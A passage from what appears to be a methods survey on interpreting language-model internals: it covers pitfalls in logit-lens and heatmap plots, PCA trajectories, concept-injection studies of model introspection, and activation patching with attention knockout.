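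Probability plots can hide large changes near zero. Log-odds of −10 and −6 correspond to probabilities of 0.005% and 0.25%, which look the same in most plots. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied a Qwen model told not to use a certain word. The word's lens probability stayed near zero up to layer 21 and changed sharply in layers 22 to 27. Rana reads the flat part as a sign that the model had not yet settled on a word, but the probabilities alone cannot show this. Activation patching gave better evidence that the instruction acts late. Restoring activations from a run without the instruction changed the word's probability by up to 0.38 when done in layers 20 to 27, but had no effect in early layers.

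Brunello and colleagues noticed a similar step when Mistral 7B reversed a number incorrectly. The wrong digit's probability jumped one layer later than the correct digits' did, which they took as a symptom of low confidence. As support, they cited the wrong digit's lower probability in the last layers. But the later jump and the lower final probability may be the same observation. If two digits both gain 1 in log-odds per layer and one starts 1 behind, that digit reaches 50% one layer later and also finishes lower, for example at 98.2% instead of 99.3%.

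Their tool's default decoder can produce a rise by itself. It blends the model's input and output word matrices, giving the output matrix more weight at each successive layer. If a cell never changes, and its log-odds for a word are −5 under the input matrix and +5 under the output matrix, the blend reproduces every row of the table above over ten layers. Decoding all layers with one fixed matrix shows whether the cell itself changed.

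### Scores, ranks and entropy

Lincroft and colleagues say the usual alternatives to probability are rank and entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread across words, so it doesn't show which word is most probable. In the table, entropy is the same at layers 0 and 10, even though the lens strongly favours the other word at layer 0.

Raw scores, or logits, count a layer's contribution the same wherever it falls on the scale. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends the difference between two words' logits, which is nearly linear in the residual stream. In the two-word example, a component that lowers this difference by 1 would cut a probability of 50% to 27%, but the same change would cut a probability of 99.3% only to 98.2%. A single word's logit is harder to interpret, because a layer may raise every word's logit equally without changing the prediction.

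*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) plots both logits and probabilities. Logits reveal components that push an answer down, while probabilities make it easier to compare models whose logits have different scales. In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model answering multiple-choice questions, the predicted letter's logit and probability both rose most at layers 26 and 29. Yet patching showed that layer 24 already determined which letter the model would choose, so a rise that appears in both measures can still come after the layer that determines the answer.

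Plotting ranks turns gradual changes into jumps, since a word's rank doesn't change until it overtakes another word or is overtaken. Grouping by final rank can also create a pattern. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) sorts four answer options by the model's final ranking and plots each group's average rank at every layer. At the last layer, the averages must be exactly 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the early rankings are unrelated to the final one, all four averages start near 2.5, so the lines must spread apart in any model. The paper defines the "hard decision layer" as the one with the steepest improvement for the eventual winner, a definition that some layer will always meet.

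The suddenness of the change can still be informative. In a Qwen model on one set of questions, the winner's average rank went from 2.31 to 1.04 at layer 25. Accuracy, which doesn't depend on grouping by the final ranking, rose from 0.31 to 0.70 at the same layer and ended at 0.72. The change was less complete in a Llama model, where accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.59 at the chosen layer and reached 0.74 by the end.

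The same issue arises in the debate about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows how a pass mark can turn smooth progress into an apparent jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) guards against this by looking for simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures. In a layer plot, probability and entropy would not count as two separate measures, because both come from the same softmax.

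### Rescaling rows, columns and panels

Projections tend to grow with depth, so researchers may rescale each row to make the early layers visible. The table shows how this and two other adjustments change made-up projections at three successive tokens.

| | Raw values | Each row scaled 0 to 1 | Each column scaled 0 to 1 | Capped at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 40, 41, 44 | 0, 0.25, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 20, 20, 20 |
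| Layer 2 | 20, 22, 20 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.31, 0.39, 0.29 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Layer 1 | 11, 10, 10 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 11, 10, 10 |

When plotted on a single scale from 0 to 44, the raw values form three horizontal bands. Scaling each row separately turns them into a diagonal that seems to show a concept moving from the first token to the third. The diagonal would look just as sharp if the differences within each row were a thousand times smaller. Column scaling and capping each hide the diagonal, so they could hide a real pattern. To check whether the differences are real, a researcher can compare them with the variation between similar prompts.

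Capping the colour scale can also create a diagonal. If each cell's value is its layer number plus its position number, the grid is an even gradient. A colour scale that shows values of 4 or less as black and values of 5 or more as white turns that gradient into a sharp diagonal edge.

Rescaling makes sense when it matches something the network does. *Structural and dynamical strategies to prevent runaway excitation in reservoir computing* plots signals of very different sizes on the same scale, −1 to +1, because the part of the network that reads them is insensitive to their size. A transformer layer is also insensitive to the length of a cell's vector, which justifies dividing by that length. But the model normalises each cell separately, so scaling a row by its own minimum and maximum doesn't match anything the model does.

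Giving each panel its own scale can also hide differences in size. If an unrelated concept has the same pattern at a hundredth of the size, its panel will look identical to the main one. A shared scale shows the difference, unless a massive activation at the first token sets its upper limit.

When a plot has a row for each attention head or feature, sorting the rows by where each one peaks can produce a diagonal from almost any data. Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings of neurons. *Neuronal activation sequences in lateral prefrontal cortex encode visuospatial working memory* acknowledges that sorting can find sequences in random data. The study compares its plots with plots of shuffled data, in which the bands of activity did not appear. Another check is to choose the row order using half of the prompts and plot the other half in that order.

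### Averaging and smoothing

Averaging a grid over prompts assumes that position 4 means the same thing in each of them. Names can break this assumption because they vary in token count, and "Colosseum", for example, takes four tokens in Llama 3.1 70B. Suppose that in each of three prompts, a concept produces one bright cell, at the end of a name. The names end at positions 2, 3 and 4, and the longer ones take more processing, so the cells are in layers 4, 6 and 8. The average shows a faint diagonal of three cells, each a third as bright as the original, although no prompt has more than one bright cell. Aligning the prompts by role, such as "last token of the name", puts all three cells in one column. Plotting a few individual prompts next to the average would also reveal the problem.

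Small differences in timing can look like an additional process. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example in which every neuron carries the same bell-shaped signal, but neuron i is early by a small amount τᵢ. Its response is approximately

aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

where z′ is the signal's rate of change. An analysis that looks for separate components then finds a second one shaped like z′, although there is only one signal. Pooling prompts in which the same rise happens at layer 14, 15 or 16 can have this effect too.

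Averaging can also make sudden changes look gradual. If ten prompts each jump from 0 to 1 at a different layer, their average rises by 0.1 at each of those layers. *Darkness Visible* (2026) plots how often a lens's top word is correct in a 12-layer model, and accuracy climbs gradually to 39%. The paper also reports the layer at which each token's correct word first reaches the top, which a plot of the average cannot show. The correct word came top at some layer for 47% of tokens, so for at least 8% of tokens it reached the top and later dropped.

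Interpolation fills the space between cells with values that nobody measured. If the only bright cells are at layer 10, position 3 and at layer 11, position 4, smoothing joins them into a diagonal band, although there is no layer 10.5. Drawing each cell as a plain square avoids this. Lines between selected layers also interpolate. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) plots five of the 28 layers of a Qwen model and connects them, so the lines don't show the path through the other 23.

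### Choosing the example after seeing the plot

If one prompt in twenty produces a convincing diagonal by chance, a researcher who tries twenty prompts has a 64% chance of finding at least one. The researcher may not mean to mislead anyone. One of the philosophy students who tested a word grid for Lincroft and colleagues wanted to see rhymes, but the first prompt led to a word that didn't rhyme, and only a revised prompt gave the intended contrast. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that refining prompts in this way makes it harder to tell a pilot from a test. Even a single prompt can produce 180 different pictures if the researcher can choose from four measures, three ways of scaling, three colour limits and five candidate words.

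Choosing the tracked word afterwards has the same effect. Brunello and colleagues knew that the missing digit was 8 when they searched the grids for it, and they found an 8 in an MLP output. Mistral 7B has 32 layers, and the tool can decode four kinds of vector in each, so one column has 128 places to look. If each had an independent 1% chance of showing an 8, at least one would do so 72% of the time. The true rate is unknown, but Brunello and colleagues could have estimated it by searching for other digits or in examples the model got right.

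A researcher can avoid the problem by fixing the prompts, the word and the plot settings before looking at the test data. This is harder to enforce with language models than with a future survey. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone can run a released model repeatedly before registering a plan, and so proposes registering the analysis for a model that does not exist yet. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of how researchers score descriptions of neurons, used a less demanding method. It set decision rules before two groups of follow-up analyses and labelled the analyses that came later.

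### Smooth arcs from random steps

Some plots leave out the grid and show a token's path through space, with one point for its vector at each layer. To fit thousands of dimensions on a page, researchers use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports "smooth and coherent curves" ordered by layer in three Llama models. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports "structured, curving trajectories" from a related method.

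Random steps produce such curves too. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a point that moves by a fresh random step each time. They proved that for a long walk of n steps in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the position along component k at step t is proportional to

(1/k) · cos(πkt / n)

and that this component accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component therefore gets 61% and the second 15%. If x is the first coordinate, scaled to run from 1 to −1, the second is x² − ½, so the plot is a parabola.

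Random steps in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to each other, so the squared distance between two points on a random walk is roughly proportional to the number of steps between them, whichever directions the steps took. PCA depends only on the distances between points, so every such walk looks nearly the same in a PCA plot. A residual stream is also a running sum, and a model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates has far more dimensions than steps.

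Shinn (2023) showed in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* that the problem extends beyond random walks. Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that PCA finds wave-like components in any data that change smoothly or contain shifted copies of one signal, even if nothing in the data oscillates.

In a forum post, *The purposeful drunkard*, Dmitry Vaintrob describes seeing such plots of neural network layers. Readers had taken the two axes for two behaviours, one that develops with depth and one that peaks in the middle layers and then fades, but the parabola has this same form. However, a comment under the post cautions that when a process really does develop in stages, the turning point of the arc may mark its middle.

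To check an arc, a researcher can flip the signs of a random selection of the vectors that the layers added, sum them again and repeat the PCA. If the arc survives, its shape is not evidence of organised processing. Shuffling the order of the layers is a poor substitute because it destroys the smoothness that a random walk also has. In *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025) compared the paths of words through BERT with simulated random paths and found more sharp turns than chance would give. But BERT rescales each vector after every addition, which partly undoes earlier steps and can cause sharper turns, so a fairer simulation would include the rescaling.

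Liu and colleagues' curves also combine many prompts. Independent random walks would not all follow one curve, so the prompts must share much of what each layer adds. This is a real finding, but the shared part can still be an arbitrary sequence of steps. Subtracting each layer's average over prompts before the PCA removes the shared part and leaves the differences between prompts. Their comparison between models is more informative than the smoothness of the curves. In a model trained only on safety data, the main direction they track had a cosine of 0.84 with a common reference, compared with more than 0.98 in models trained on general data.

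The choice of which points to plot can also change the pattern. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applied PCA to successive stages of training and got fairly different curves depending on how it spaced the stages. Plotting all layers and then every second layer is a quick way to check a plot across layers for the same problem.

### What to publish beside the figure

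Readers can check for most of these problems if they have the raw value of every cell, before any scaling, capping or averaging. The caption should name the plotted quantity, give the limits of the colour scale and say whether all panels share it. It should also give the rule for choosing the prompts and the tracked word, and how many others the researcher tried. A caption might read, "Log-odds of 'Rome', scale −5 to +5 in both panels, no smoothing; first of 40 prompts written before any plotting, the other 39 in the appendix."

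The second panel should show the same plot for an unrelated concept, such as "Tuesday", with the same prompts and scale. The researcher should also do the same amount of searching for both panels. If "Rome" was picked as the clearest of thirty words, it should be compared with the clearest of thirty unrelated words.

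## Injecting a known signal and following it

In an injection experiment, researchers supply the signal themselves, so they don't have to infer its source as they would from a plot of an ordinary run. They run the model twice on the same text, adding a known vector at chosen layers and token positions in the second run, and then subtract the first run from the second. The injection must have caused any remaining difference, apart from numerical noise.

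Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this method to test whether Anthropic's Claude models can report changes to their own activations. To get a vector for a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same prompt with other words. Lindsey calls adding such a vector to the residual stream concept injection. If it happens after layer L, the cell at each chosen position i becomes

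h′ᵢ(L) = hᵢ(L) + c·v

where v is the concept vector scaled to length one and c is the strength. For every cell in the grid, the researcher then computes

δᵢ(l) = h′ᵢ(l) − hᵢ(l)

and makes two plots. The length ‖δ‖ shows how much the cell changed, and the projection v·δ shows how much of the change lies along the injected vector.

Part of the grid must stay blank, because the injection cannot change cells below it or to its left. Faint differences elsewhere may be numerical noise. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found that repeating a computation did not always reproduce their saved activations within the tolerance they had set. The difference between two runs without the injection shows how large this noise is.

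### The copy that the residual connection carries

The columns above the injected tokens are the easiest to misread, because the residual connection carries c·v to the top of the network even if no layer responds to it. Meanwhile, the rest of the vector grows by about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL. The table shows the result when the injected vector starts out as long as the clean cell's vector, stays at right angles to it, and has no effect on any layer.

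| Layers after injection | Length of clean vector | Projection of the difference, v·δ | Injected length relative to clean vector | Cosine between the two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 155 | 100 | 64% | 0.84 |
| 20 | 241 | 100 | 41% | 0.92 |

No layer has acted on the injected vector, but a reader of the projection plot would conclude that the model holds on to the concept for 20 layers. A reader of the relative lengths would conclude that the concept fades, and a reader of the cosines would conclude that the model recovers from a disturbance.

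In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report such a recovery in Llama 3.1 8B. After an injection, the cosine between the disturbed and clean streams returned towards 1, and v·δ decayed exponentially. They conclude that the network actively weakens the injected signal. The rising cosine is poor evidence for this, since growth of the stream alone would raise it. The fall in v·δ is better evidence because growth leaves v·δ unchanged, so later layers must have written something that points against v.

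Hahami and colleagues give two explanations for why the model could report early injections but not late ones. The one that fits better is that too few layers remain after a late injection to carry the signal to the answer and turn it into a response. They also attribute the difference partly to this recovery, but a late injection has fewer layers in which to decay before the output.

The strength of the injection complicates such comparisons too. Rubin and colleagues estimate that a strength of 5 is about twice the length of a typical cell's vector at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. At higher layers, where vectors are longer, the same strength is a smaller disturbance. They therefore set the strength as a multiple of the typical vector length at the injection layer.

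To see what the layers did, a researcher can subtract the carried copy. By the addition rule,

δᵢ(l) = c·v + Σ (k from L to l−1) [Δaᵢ(k) + Δmᵢ(k)]

where Δa and Δm are the changes in the attention and MLP outputs between the two runs. The layers' response is therefore δ − c·v at the injected tokens. In the table's example, it is zero everywhere. If later layers erased the injected vector completely, the projection of their response onto v would be −c. A researcher who injects at several layers has to subtract the sum of all the vectors added so far. The subtraction is not exact in models such as BERT, which normalise the stream itself.

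### Why the response is hard to predict

Each cell in the residual stream is the sum of the layers' outputs, but John Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that this gives researchers much less than they often suppose. An injected vector v changes the layers' outputs, mainly through the nonlinear steps in the MLPs and normalisation. The later cell is therefore not the old cell plus v, or plus any simple function of v.

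Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections is linear in the same sense, since each of its activations is one times the latest layer's output plus zero times the earlier ones. Additive edits often work in transformers, perhaps because residual connections make it easier to learn functions that use them. But Hewitt thinks researchers should justify each method by its results rather than by the architecture.

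The formula for δ is consistent with this argument. Doubling c doubles the carried copy, but the sum of Δa and Δm may double, level off or change direction.

An injection can have effects unrelated to its concept because of normalisation. Suppose the injected vector is four times as long as the cell's original vector and at right angles to it. Their sum is √17, or about 4.1, times as long as the original, so normalisation shrinks the cell's original content to 24% of its usual size in the copy that the next layer reads. Later tokens may then change because they receive less of the original word, whether or not they receive any of the injected concept.

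### What counts as movement

A later token that received no injection has no carried copy of the vector, so any difference there must have come through attention. Rubin and colleagues checked this by injecting a vector into one of nine sentences and blocking all attention from later tokens to that sentence after the injection layer. The difference at the later tokens fell to exactly zero.

This reasoning applies only if the injection stops before the token in question. Lindsey's injections continued throughout the model's answer, so the column for each answer token received the signal directly. A bright final column in such an experiment would not show that the signal had moved there from earlier tokens.

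Even a difference at an uninjected token shows only that something moved, not necessarily the concept. Rubin and colleagues also injected random vectors, eight times as long as a typical cell, into three networks with random weights. They then trained a probe to identify, from a later cell, which sentence had received the injection. Its accuracy was 31.5% immediately after the list of sentences and 21.5% 256 tokens later, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Since these networks were untrained, the architecture alone can spread a disturbance along the sequence.

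If injecting "bread" produces a positive v·δ at the last token, a researcher can test whether the effect is specific to bread by injecting an unrelated concept, such as "justice", at the same strength and measuring the projection onto the bread vector again. Only the amount by which the projection is larger for "bread" than for "justice" is specific to bread. The projection can also miss a real transfer, because an attention head may write the concept in a different direction from the one it read. A plot of δ's length would still show the change.

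Injections need to be tested at several strengths because strong ones disrupt the model. Lindsey got the best results from Claude Opus 4.1 at strengths 2 and 4. At lower strengths, the model typically reported nothing. At high strengths, it sometimes wrote garbled text or treated the concept as part of its surroundings. For example, after an injection of "dust", it mentioned a faint speck of dust. A pattern that appears only at high strength may be part of this disruption.

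Comparisons with random vectors of equal length have given mixed results. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed three models a list of ten words, injected a vector at one word or none, and asked which position they had changed. With the positions numbered 0 to 9, the models located concept vectors 48% to 84% of the time and random vectors 0% to 7%. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to what the vector represents, not just to a large disturbance.

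But their selection procedure favours the concept vectors. They chose the layer and strength that worked best for concept vectors, then kept the 300 most successful words from a large vocabulary. They did not select the random vectors this way. A fairer comparison would pick the best from an equally large set of random vectors, at a layer and strength tuned for them.

Rubin and colleagues found a much smaller difference in OLMo 3 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. With injections at layer 6, the model identified the right sentence in 42.8% of trials with concept vectors and 32.6% with random ones. But it had to name one of the nine sentences, whereas the models in the other study could answer "none".

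The signal may also take an indirect route. When Zou and colleagues injected a word, the heads that selected the position increased their attention from the end of the prompt to the token just after the word, but not to the word itself. A plot of only the injected and final columns would leave out this intermediate step.

### Removing the injection before the question

As a transformer reads a text, it caches the keys and values that attention computes for each token, so that later tokens can use them. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used this cache to separate an injection from the model's answer. They wrote both the user's and the model's parts of a conversation's first turn in advance, then ran the turn through Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers, while adding a concept vector at layers 21 to 42. They then removed the vector, asked the model whether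 it detected an injected thought, and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

The design rules out two explanations. The model could not have detected the injection from strange text it had written, because the text was the same with and without injection. The injected vector also could not have acted directly on the answer, because the carried copy is zero in the columns for the question and answer. Any difference there must have come through attention to the cached first turn.

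Injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3% with a plain question, but from 0.8% to 39.9% when the prompt included both the summary of Lindsey's paper and a document about how information flows through the cache. Random noise of equal length had almost no effect.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the logit lens at the answer position. The probability of "yes" began to rise near layer 48, peaked at close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. They suggest that training may have taught the model to deny such experiences, but they did not test this.

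The curve doesn't show that the signal reached the answer position at layer 48. Later tokens can attend to the altered cells soon after layer 21, and a logit-lens probability may not reveal what they receive. Plotting ‖δ‖ at the answer position would better estimate when the signal arrived.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) also reports the late drop in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials where the model denied any injection, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in clean runs, but this increase shrank in the late layers. Injection lowered the ratio for simple questions whose correct answer was "no", so a general push towards "yes" does not explain the increase.

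Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran similar checks and found that injection moved the answers to obvious questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, but moved answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. With some prompts, these answers moved more than the answer about injection did, so part of the effect may come from the model's uncertainty.

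They also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine. At layer 62, with the same document in the prompt, the readout contained 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept, more than noise alone would produce. However, the readout was "programming" in almost every trial where that was the injected concept, but also in many trials with other concepts. The team say in a forum post, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, that they chose the nine concepts partly because the model detected them well.

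Lederman and Mahowald point out that such a readout shows that the injected content persists, but not that the model recognises it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Their document's effect also varied between models. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because the model then output "yes" in 97% of trials without an injection.

### What the model's answer depends on

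An injection can make a model say "yes" just by raising the score of that word. Hahami and colleagues found this in Llama 3.1 8B, which at first seemed to detect injections at layer 0 with 97.3% accuracy. The injection raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 when the model was asked about injections, and by 3.22 when it was asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases correlated at 0.999.

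*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), by several of the same researchers, reports the same result for this model. The result may not apply to larger models. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 unrelated questions during injection and found no increase in "yes" answers. On the main task, Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and it gave no false alarms in 100 trials without injection.

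Asking which sentence received the injection avoids the problem, because a push towards "yes" does not favour any particular sentence. In a test with ten sentences, Hahami and colleagues' model identified the right one up to 88% of the time. When they studied its attention using five sentences, the final token's attention rose most towards the injected sentence in all 32 heads of the layer just after the injection. This looks like a general reaction to an unusual vector rather than something done by heads that specialise in the task.

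A signal can also reach the answer position without the model using it. Rubin and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 3 32B saved during training. They injected the signal at layer 0 and trained a probe on the last token's cell at layer 24. After 8.4 billion training tokens, the probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than guessing. In the fully pretrained model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. But when they injected the signal at layer 6, the same model got only 37.7% right, so a low score at one injection layer doesn't show that the model would do badly at every layer.

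In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced a model's answer about whether a concept had been injected to specific components. They injected 500 concepts into Google's Gemma 3 27B at layer 37. Replacing the layer 45 MLP's output with its average from runs without an injection cut the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any component. They also found features that normally promote the answer "no" and become less active during an injection. Resetting the most important of these features to their values from runs without an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their values from injected runs into runs without an injection raised detection to at most 25.1%, so these features account for only part of the mechanism.

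Macar and colleagues found that removing whole attention layers had little effect, but Zou and colleagues traced the answer to attention heads. A group of 32 heads influenced whether a model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. Zou and colleagues then combined the 32 heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the later heads' outputs from an injection at a second position. The models named the second position in 38% to 40% of trials and the first in 3% to 5%.

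A difference in where the signal was injected may explain this disagreement. Zou and colleagues injected it at a single earlier token, so only attention could carry it to the answer position. If Macar and colleagues followed Lindsey's procedure and also injected at the answer position, the signal was already there, and an MLP could respond to it directly.

Researchers also dispute whether detection depends on the concept. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts and found that models often reported an injection but named the wrong concept. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections but named only 13.9% of the concepts correctly. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often after injections in middle and late layers.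 They conclude that the model detects something unusual without identifying it, and that correct names come from the injection's continuing influence on the model's words.

This is compatible with Zou and colleagues' finding that concept vectors work better than random ones. Some directions may trigger detection more easily than others, even if the resulting "yes" contains no information about the concept. Macar and colleagues' results also suggest separate mechanisms. When they made the model guess the concept, resetting the features that promote "no" had a much smaller effect on whether it could name the concept, lowering its success from 57.7% to 46.2%.

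Some reports of injection were clearly unreliable. In 29% of trials at one setting, Qwen3-235B generated the claim that it felt as if it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as one into itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore base their later experiments on layers where this happened less.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can tell an injection from unusual text. In some trials, they used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish between the two. Zou and colleagues found few such errors when they replaced a word in their list with the concept's name. However, one odd word in a list of unrelated words may not be unusual enough to test this.

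Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting anything unusual rather than monitoring their own activations. They note that a simple rule could detect injections by reporting a change whenever a vector exceeds a certain length. The rule's answers would be correct and would depend causally on the injected signal, but producing them would not require any representation of the concept or of the model's own processing.

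## Testing a path by replacing activations and cutting attention

An injected vector comes from outside the run, so the model may respond to it in ways that don't occur on ordinary text. Activation patching instead uses vectors the model produced on another prompt.

### Three runs and one score

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates activation patching with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

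1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved value from the clean run. Everything after that point proceeds normally.

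Let LD be the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". The normalised effect of the patch is

effect = (LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)) / (LD(clean) − LD(corrupted))

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change LD, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. If LD is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run, the effect is 3.5/7, or 0.5. Repeating the patched run for every cell gives a patching heatmap.

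Two cells in such a heatmap are bright whatever the model has learned. If the prompts differ in a single token, replacing that token's starting vector turns the corrupted run into the clean one, so the effect is 1. Replacing the top cell of the last column also gives 1, because the model computes its prediction from that vector. An apparent path from the lower left to the upper right therefore has the expected endpoints even in an untrained network. Training determines the layer at which the effect moves from one column to another, and whether it passes through other columns on the way.

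The score measures only the effect of what differs between the two prompts. A component that responds identically to both shows no effect in the plot, however much the answer depends on it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives several alternatives for the Colosseum prompt. Patching from an Italian translation would show where the model represents the language, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" would show where it determines which attribute to give.

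A patch can also produce a large effect without restoring anything. In the example, the corrupted run strongly prefers "Rome". A patch that damaged the model so that it gave both cities the same score would raise LD from −3 to 0, an effect of 3/7, or 0.43. Plotting the two cities' scores separately would reveal this, because the score for "Rome" would fall but the score for "Paris" would not rise.

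### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, copying corrupted activations into the clean run to see what breaks the behaviour. The two directions can give opposite answers. Suppose a component C produces the right output from the signals of two earlier components, A and B:

| How C works | Restore A alone | Break A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | The behaviour breaks |
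| C needs either A or B | The behaviour returns | No effect |

Restoration therefore tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and breaking tests whether it is necessary to keep it.

Restoration can also make a component seem responsible for computation done in earlier layers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's output brings "Prize" back, because the saved value already includes the head's effect. Restoring only the head does nothing if the corrupted prompt also lacks "Peace". A bright cell in a restoration heatmap therefore marks a place where enough information has accumulated to recover the answer, which may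 be well above the layer that computed that information.

### Components that compensate

Breaking a component can have little effect because later components make up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct word's final score. ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, the part of that score which the head itself writes. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score, and a replacement output from unrelated text adds nothing. If the final score drops by only 0.2, later computation has made up the other 0.3. Anyone looking only at the output would see less than half of the head's contribution.

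Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of individual heads in models of several families and sizes, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied so much from token to token that the correct word's score sometimes rose after the replacement.

Some of this repair requires no backup component. Removing a head often shortens the final vector, and the last normalisation then enlarges everything that remains. For a head whose output no other attention or MLP layer reads,

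Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after the removal. If the correct word's score is 15, ΔDE is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation could account for about 30% of self-repair. It matters most when a researcher replaces a head's output with zeros, which can change the vector's length considerably.

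Other repair comes from identifiable heads. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about Mary and John, after removing the three heads that copy the correct name to the output. Two later heads normally lower that name's score. They lowered it less after the removal, which explained 39% of the repair. Several other heads contributed little in ordinary runs but raised the name's score once the three were gone.

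A model may use a cell even if intervening on that cell doesn't break the behaviour, because other components can compensate. This compensation is usually partial, so a sensitive measure such as the logit difference often still shows an effect. A researcher can also replace the activations of the suspected backup components at the same time, or hold later components at their clean values to isolate the cell's direct effect.

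### Cutting an edge

Replacing a cell's vector changes what every later component reads from it, so the test doesn't show which route the effect took. If breaking component A changes the model's output, A may have acted on that output directly, or only through a later component B. Path patching separates these cases by changing A's output only for one chosen receiver.

For movement between token positions, a simpler test is to block attention. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, call this attention knockout. To stop position r from reading position c, they change the attention score in every head of a layer to

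score(r, c) = −∞

before the softmax, which makes the attention weight exactly zero. The cell at c keeps its content, and other positions can still read it.

The test covered about 1,200 facts in each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using prompts that the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", completed with "Apple". Each trial blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL or five of GPT-J. Stopping the last position from attending to the subject, "Beats Music", lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60% in the middle-to-upper layers. Stopping it from attending to the words that express the relation lowered the probability by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject does.

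Geva and colleagues then decoded each layer's attention output into words. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the final answer ranked first in the output of at least one layer. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this share to 30.2%. In the cases where attention extracted the answer, the answer's average rank in the subject's cell was about 1,000th, so attention was apparently selecting one attribute from many instead of copying an answer that already ranked first. These ranks are approximate because they come from the logit lens, but the drop after blocking doesn't depend on reading the subject's cell correctly.

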